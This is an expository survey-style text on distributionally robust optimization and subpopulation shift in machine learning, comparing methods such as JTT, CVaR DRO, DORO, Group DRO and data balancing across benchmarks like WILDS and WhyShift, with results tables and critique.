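1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
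4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

If the network trains for too many epochs in step 1, it fits every example and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked best. The error set then contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 19 percent of it, which implies about 257 images in total. With λ = 50, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2 percent of the training data to about 14 percent.

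Liu and colleagues tested JTT on the three Group DRO tasks and on CivilComments, where the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic and the groups depend on which identities it mentions. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
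| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75 percent of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.6 percent with ERM to 88.0 percent with JTT, but only to 92.9 percent with Group DRO.

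### Why CVaR DRO did worse than JTT

CVaR DRO and JTT both give extra weight to high-loss examples without using group labels. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to CVaR DRO reselecting these examples at every step, while JTT selects them once. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO at times upweighted as few as 20 percent of the waterbirds on land, while JTT upweighted nearly 90 percent of them throughout. On CelebA, CVaR DRO identified blond men with slightly higher precision than JTT, but it selected so few examples that it upweighted only 13 percent of the blond men, compared with nearly 95 percent for JTT.

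To test the explanation, Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during the second stage, using the errors of the model being trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7 percent with the fixed set, compared with 77.1 percent when the set was updated every 10 epochs, 72.1 every 20, 86.8 every 30 and 88.6 every 50. Frequent updates therefore lowered accuracy, but occasional ones did not and may have raised it. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that a fixed error set appears to be critical, and the test covered only one dataset.

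The choice of α may also be part of the problem. CVaR DRO worked best on Waterbirds with α set to 0.2, far above the smallest group's share of 0.012, so the best-performing version lacked the guarantee that had motivated the method.

Namkoong's work influenced JTT mainly as a point of comparison. For CVaR DRO, Liu and colleagues cite the 2019 draft by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong and use the training method of Levy and colleagues. They devote a section to how JTT differs from CVaR DRO. JTT's objective has no worst case, since both stages are ERM. Liu and colleagues credit Sagawa and colleagues with the observation behind the first stage, that a suitably restricted ERM model fits the groups where the spurious correlation holds and fails on the others. They name Learning from Failure and similar two-model methods as the closest earlier work. Sagawa, Koh and Liang, who wrote Group DRO with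 one other co-author, also co-wrote JTT.

### Separating hard examples from bad data

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) took up a question Hashimoto and colleagues had left open in 2018, which was whether one algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. On the COMPAS recidivism dataset, they found that CVaR and χ² DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated widely during training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 that an ERM model fitted worst, and both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, both methods deteriorated again, while ERM changed little. The label-flipping result is stronger evidence that outliers harm DRO, because removing the hardest fifth of the data would help any method that concentrates on hard examples.

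Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the earlier example where ten mislabeled examples took all the weight from the minority, DORO with ε = 0.1 discards exactly those ten, and CVaR can then concentrate on the minority. But if the data had no mislabeled examples, the same ε would discard the entire minority. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of how much of the data is bad.

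DORO improved on CVaR DRO on all three datasets that Zhai and colleagues tried. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, with groups that differ from those in the JTT experiments:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| DORO with CVaR | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |

Zhai and colleagues see this as a positive answer to the 2018 question. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), however, DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee, can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, and has error bounds that can be weaker than the standard ones in robust statistics.

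### When the weights make no difference

The four researchers behind DORO then raised a more basic problem, which also applies to clean data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that some large models end up almost the same however the training method weights the examples. The argument is simplest for a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step changes the parameters by

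−η · Σ qᵢ · eᵢ · xᵢ,

where η is the step size and, for example i, qᵢ is the weight, eᵢ the prediction error and xᵢ the input. Whatever the weights are, the change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every training label exactly. ERM ends there, and so does any reweighting method that brings the training error to zero. The weights affect only the path.

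Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks and proved a similar one for linear classifiers. They also showed that a penalty on large parameters makes little difference unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the model's fit to the training data. This helps explain why Group DRO needed strong regularization or early stopping on CelebA.

Their experiments used only six images of digits, on which ERM, group reweighting and Group DRO converged to the same linear model. The theorems also do not cover early stopping or networks of ordinary width, so they do not contradict the gains from JTT. But they suggest that these gains depend heavily on when training stops and how strong the regularization is.

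### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether such elaborate methods were necessary. Their simplest alternative, class reweighting, samples each class equally often and needs no group labels in training. Another, group subsampling, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

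| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

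ERM's results changed the most from those of Liu and colleagues, with worst-group accuracy rising from 72.6 to 85.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 79.7 percent on CelebA. JTT's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrank from 14.1 points to 0.1. Liu and colleagues had also tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, so a more thorough hyperparameter search may account for much of the difference. JTT kept a clear lead over ERM only on CivilComments, where class reweighting did about as well as JTT.

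JTT may work partly by balancing classes. When Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, even though the background predicts the correct label for these images. They suspected that such images were in the error set because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

Group DRO still had a large advantage on MultiNLI, where the next-best method, sampling groups equally often, reached 69.6 percent. On the other three datasets, group subsampling came within 1.3 points of group DRO or beat it, and was much faster.

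### Labels are still needed for validation

All these comparisons used group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues measured what happens to worst-group accuracy when the developer has no such labels and tunes for average accuracy instead:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
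|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Without validation labels, all three did worse than ERM had done with those labels (72.6 and 47.2 percent). Idrissi and colleagues also found that performance depended on validation labels. Across their four datasets, tuning for average accuracy lowered JTT's score by 19.7 points and ERM's by 15.6, which put ERM ahead.

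A few labels can be enough. JTT reached 86.9 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only 119 labeled validation images, though with half as many it reached only 76.0 percent. But that validation set contains unusually many examples of rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land. A random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues also point out that the developer has to know which spurious correlation to label.

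This is a serious limitation for methods meant to protect unknown groups. Zhai and colleagues tried to choose DORO models without group labels, for example by picking the one with the lowest CVaR on the validation data. None of the strategies they tried was satisfactory, and they left the problem open.

### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who must label some data for validation can also train on part of it. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) first trains a whole network with ERM, without group labels. It then retrains only the final layer, a linear classifier, by applying Group DRO to separate data with group labels. The idea is that the network has already learned features that distinguish the rare groups, but its final layer weights them badly. The second stage needs separate data because the network may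 have memorized the examples from the first. Retraining so few parameters also makes Group DRO less likely to overfit a small group.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their method compares well with Group DRO and JTT on the same four datasets. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues independently found that retraining the last layer on held-out data improves group robustness. They focused on the features the network learns, while Nguyen and colleagues focused more on keeping Group DRO from overfitting.

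Large pretrained models also seem to contain features that can separate the groups. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) studied models such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with text. Without further training, one version of CLIP correctly classified 36.6 percent of the images in the worst Waterbirds group. Training a linear classifier on its features with ERM raised average accuracy slightly but cut worst-group accuracy to 7.9 percent.

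Zhang and Ré instead train a small network on top of the frozen features. It moves images of the same class closer together if CLIP places them far apart, and separates nearby images of different classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over the pretrained models alone across nine benchmarks. The method uses no group labels in training, and its objective does not involve a worst case over distributions.

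## Subpopulation shift as a question of reliability, 2021–2026

Most of the evidence for Group DRO and JTT came from a few datasets, including Waterbirds, which is artificial. Researchers did not know whether the methods would also help with natural shifts, such as a move to a new hospital or a later year. To find out, they built benchmarks, which are shared datasets with fixed scoring rules.

### WILDS

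In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with help from specialists in each application. Every example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a demographic group. One dataset, CivilComments, tests subpopulation shift, in which the test domains all occur in the training data, and models are scored by their accuracy on the worst domain. Five others test domain generalization, in which the test domains are entirely new, and the remaining four combine the two.

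These are the results for five of the datasets. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam, which uses an F1 score averaged over species.

| Dataset and task | Shift | ERM without the shift | ERM with the shift | Group DRO with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumors in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
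| iWildCam, animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| FMoW, land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, sentiment of reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 14 points on CivilComments and scored below it on the other nine datasets, though some of those differences are within the noise. The theory would predict this pattern, because Group DRO offers no guarantee for groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

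Even on CivilComments, simple upsampling, rather than the worst-case objective, may account for about 10 of the 14 points gained. Two methods designed for other problems reached 65.6 and 66.3 percent there, and Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to sampling the minority domain more often.

Koh, Sagawa and Percy Liang, who reported these mostly negative results, had also written the Group DRO paper. They credit the method to Hu and colleagues and to their own earlier paper, and trace it back to Meinshausen and Bühlmann. They cite Duchi and Namkoong separately, for the idea of protecting every subpopulation above a certain size.

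One dataset that Koh and colleagues left out of the benchmark shows another limit of reweighting. They trained a model to predict which pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90 percent of the stops. Training only on these groups did not reduce the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and giving a group more weight cannot fix that.

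On medical data, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) also found that no method consistently improved on ERM across patient subpopulations. Balanced sampling and choosing models by their worst-case performance typically did better than DRO. However, some patient groups were small, so the study may have lacked the power to detect real differences.

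### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the results depended on the kind of subpopulation shift. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

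They distinguished four kinds of shift by what happens to the label and to other attributes of an example, such as a photograph's background. They also tested whether balancing the data helps when training the network's features, or only when training the final classifier. The last two columns give the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Shift | Problem in the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
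|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is linked to the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Existing methods therefore helped with spurious correlations and rare classes but barely helped with the other two. The result in the last row is unsurprising, because reweighting cannot produce examples that the training data lack.

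In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels for training or validation, and those that need groups treated the classes as groups. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9 percent for ERM, 57.8 for CVaR DRO, 60.1 for JTT and 64.5 for Group DRO. Class-balanced sampling did about as well as Group DRO, at 64.3 percent, and retraining the last layer did best, at 66.2.

These averages depend heavily on a few datasets. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 74.7 percent. Without CheXpert, Group DRO's average lead over ERM shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0. CVaR DRO, which Yang and colleagues credit to Duchi and Namkoong, trails ERM on average because it does much worse on MultiNLI and on clinical notes. It is slightly ahead on average across the other ten datasets.

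The study also partly addressed the problem of validation without group labels. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst class peaked fell an average of 1.8 points short of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy needs no extra labels, but it can only help if the neglected group is concentrated in one class.

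Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. In medical diagnosis, for example, a model could score better on worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, while raising more false alarms.

### Workshops and a tutorial

According to his CV, Namkoong co-organized the NeurIPS workshops on distribution shifts (DistShift) in 2021, 2022 and 2023. He also ran a mentoring program for doctoral students at the 2021 workshop. In 2023 he gave a NeurIPS tutorial called "Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts".

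Over the same years, Namkoong and his coauthors moved away from finding better worst-case objectives and began to ask what had changed in the data and whether retraining was the right response.

### Finding out what changed

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a model that does worse on a target distribution Q than on its training distribution P. The cause may be a change in the inputs, a Y|X shift or both. To separate the two, they compare the relationship between inputs and label only on inputs that are common in both distributions. Let S be a distribution over these shared inputs, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under each relationship. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

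(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large if inputs that were already hard in training have become more common. The second measures the Y|X shift. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose there are two types of input, A and B. A makes up 80 percent of the training data and 20 percent of the target data. The losses on A and B are 0.1 and 0.3 in training, and 0.2 and 0.4 in the target. The method's formula for S gives each type half the weight. The average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.36, and the three terms of this increase are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.06. The second term is the Y|X shift, which accounts for nearly half of the increase.

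In practice, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, and give the most weight to inputs that it cannot tell apart. They tried the method on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. They built a different problem into the training data each time:

| Problem in the training data | Diagnosis | Remedy | Target accuracy, before and after |
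|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia data without education levels, for use in Maryland | Changed relationship | Add education levels | 61% / 70% |
| Nobody older than 25 | Inputs unseen in training | Collect data from all ages | 66% / 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed mix of familiar inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% / 80% |

Reweighting was the right remedy in only one of the three cases. Cai and colleagues had created the problems themselves, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known cause. But a developer facing an unknown shift would still have to guess which variable was missing.

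### WhyShift

The next step was to measure how common each kind of shift is in practice. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that this research had paid little attention to tabular data, despite their use in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. One would also expect Y|X shifts in tables, because a row may omit a variable needed to predict the label, whereas a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it.

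In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and two colleagues, including Namkoong, built the WhyShift benchmark from five datasets on income, health insurance, changes of address, taxi rides and traffic accidents. They first checked some popular fairness benchmarks, including COMPAS, by training a model on the largest demographic group and testing it on the smallest. The model's error was close to that of the best model trained for the smallest group, so these benchmarks contain little Y|X shift, meaning that the relationship between features and outcome differs little between the groups.

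Shifts between places were different. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Using the method of Cai and colleagues, they attributed more than half of the drop to a Y|X shift in 87 percent of the pairs. (The introduction to the same paper puts the share at 80 percent.)

They then compared 22 methods, including CVaR DRO, χ² DRO, DORO, Group DRO and JTT, in over 86,000 configurations. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven main settings and did worse than other methods in the other four. JTT and other reweighting methods were run on XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, and did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone.

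A revised version from November 2024, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covered 60,000 configurations and concluded more bluntly that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and hyperparameters mattered more than the uncertainty set's shape or radius, which Namkoong's early papers had analyzed in detail.

An income model trained in California lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because of a Y|X shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the shift was strongest among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They suspected that language was the reason, because people in these jobs rely on communication and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish. When they added a census variable for English proficiency, the drop shrank to about 2 points. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota.

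Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried adding 250 labeled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data. Examples from the group with the strongest shift improved accuracy more than a random sample did. They present the case as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

### Testing a finished model for its worst subpopulation

Namkoong continued to use worst-case reasoning but began applying it to evaluation. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024; shorter version at NeurIPS 2021) measures a trained model's worst performance on any subpopulation of share α or more. The developer chooses the attributes Z that define the subpopulations, such as age and race. The measure is the CVaR objective from the 2020 paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, with Z in place of all the inputs. It covers combinations of attributes without requiring a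 list of them. To estimate it, Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's loss from Z, average the highest predicted losses on separate data, and correct for prediction errors.

A developer who cannot choose α can instead set a limit on acceptable loss and find the smallest share α* for which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. If Z identifies the ten hard examples among the hundred from the first section, and the limit is 1.1, then α* is 0.2. The model is acceptable for every subpopulation of at least that size.

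Li and colleagues preferred evaluation to training because, in their view, training against earlier uncertainty sets often produces overly conservative models and does not scale to large networks. They also argue that these sets, including those based on f-divergences, reflect mathematical convenience and are often hard to interpret. These criticisms apply to the family of methods that Namkoong had helped to develop. Evaluation avoids the scaling problem because it works for any model, however it was trained.

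They applied the test to models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. Linear regression performed about as well as more complex models even at α = 0.05, which is a reason to prefer the simpler model. But for all of the models, the loss on the worst 5 percent was up to six times the average. The test can detect this problem but does not show how to fix it.

### In defense of worst-case training

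WhyShift is a hard and in some ways unfair test for DRO. The DRO methods ran on neural networks, while JTT and the fairness methods ran on XGBoost, which tends to do better on tabular data. Group DRO defined its groups by sex or hour of the day. Neither corresponds to English proficiency, so there was little reason to expect it to protect performance in Puerto Rico.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of tuning. They normally chose hyperparameters on data from the training distribution, and when they used target data instead, the DRO methods improved notably. This suggests that the methods can find a useful model but that developers cannot identify it without some knowledge of the shift.

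A defender of DRO can also point out that diagnosis requires labeled target data, which may not exist before deployment, and that DRO is meant for this situation. Moreover, a Y|X shift may leave no single model that works well everywhere, so retraining on existing data would often fail with any training objective.

These points limit what WhyShift proves against DRO, but they do not show that DRO works on such shifts. A developer who has target data for tuning may do better to train on them, and tuning on target data improved tree-based models too. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which Namkoong also co-wrote, adapted models using target data and described DRO as ineffective on real tabular shifts. The evidence for worst-group training is strongest where the groups are known and occur in the training data, as in CivilComments.

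### Language models and a software library

Language models often meet that condition, because developers know which sources their training text comes from. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use Group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model with Group DRO, treating each source as a group and measuring its loss relative to the reference model.
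3. Average the group weights over the course of training.
4. Train a large model with ERM on text sampled according to these weights.

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss for the same reason that Oren and colleagues corrected for hard topics. The small robust model only produces the weights. DoReMi builds directly on Group DRO and the work of Oren and colleagues, and Xie had coauthored WILDS. Those papers are DoReMi's main link to Namkoong.

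Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-group objective to preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Different groups may prefer different answers, and minimizing the average loss favors the largest group. Their method gives more weight to groups with a higher cumulative loss, much as Group DRO does.

Namkoong has also worked on data mixtures, but with a different approach. A 2025 NeurIPS paper listed on his CV treats the choice of mixture as a Bayesian optimization problem, in which small experiments guide decisions about larger ones. He still works on DRO as well. He wrote a Python library of DRO methods for machine learning with Jiashuo Liu and Tianyu Wang, who worked on WhyShift, and with Henry Lam and Jose Blanchet. The paper describing the library was under revision at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2025.

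### Uncertainty and data gathering

Namkoong wrote on his homepage in December 2024 that AI systems "extrapolate unreliably", and that making them safer and more capable depends on understanding uncertainty and acting to resolve it. His group uses autoregressive models, which generate a sequence one item at a time, to fill in data that nobody has collected yet. If the plausible completions lead to very different conclusions, the uncertainty is high and the real data is worth collecting.

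One application is choosing which examples to label when testing a model on a new distribution. Namkoong and his coauthors presented a paper on this at NeurIPS in 2024. The earlier Puerto Rico experiment was a simple demonstration of why this choice matters.
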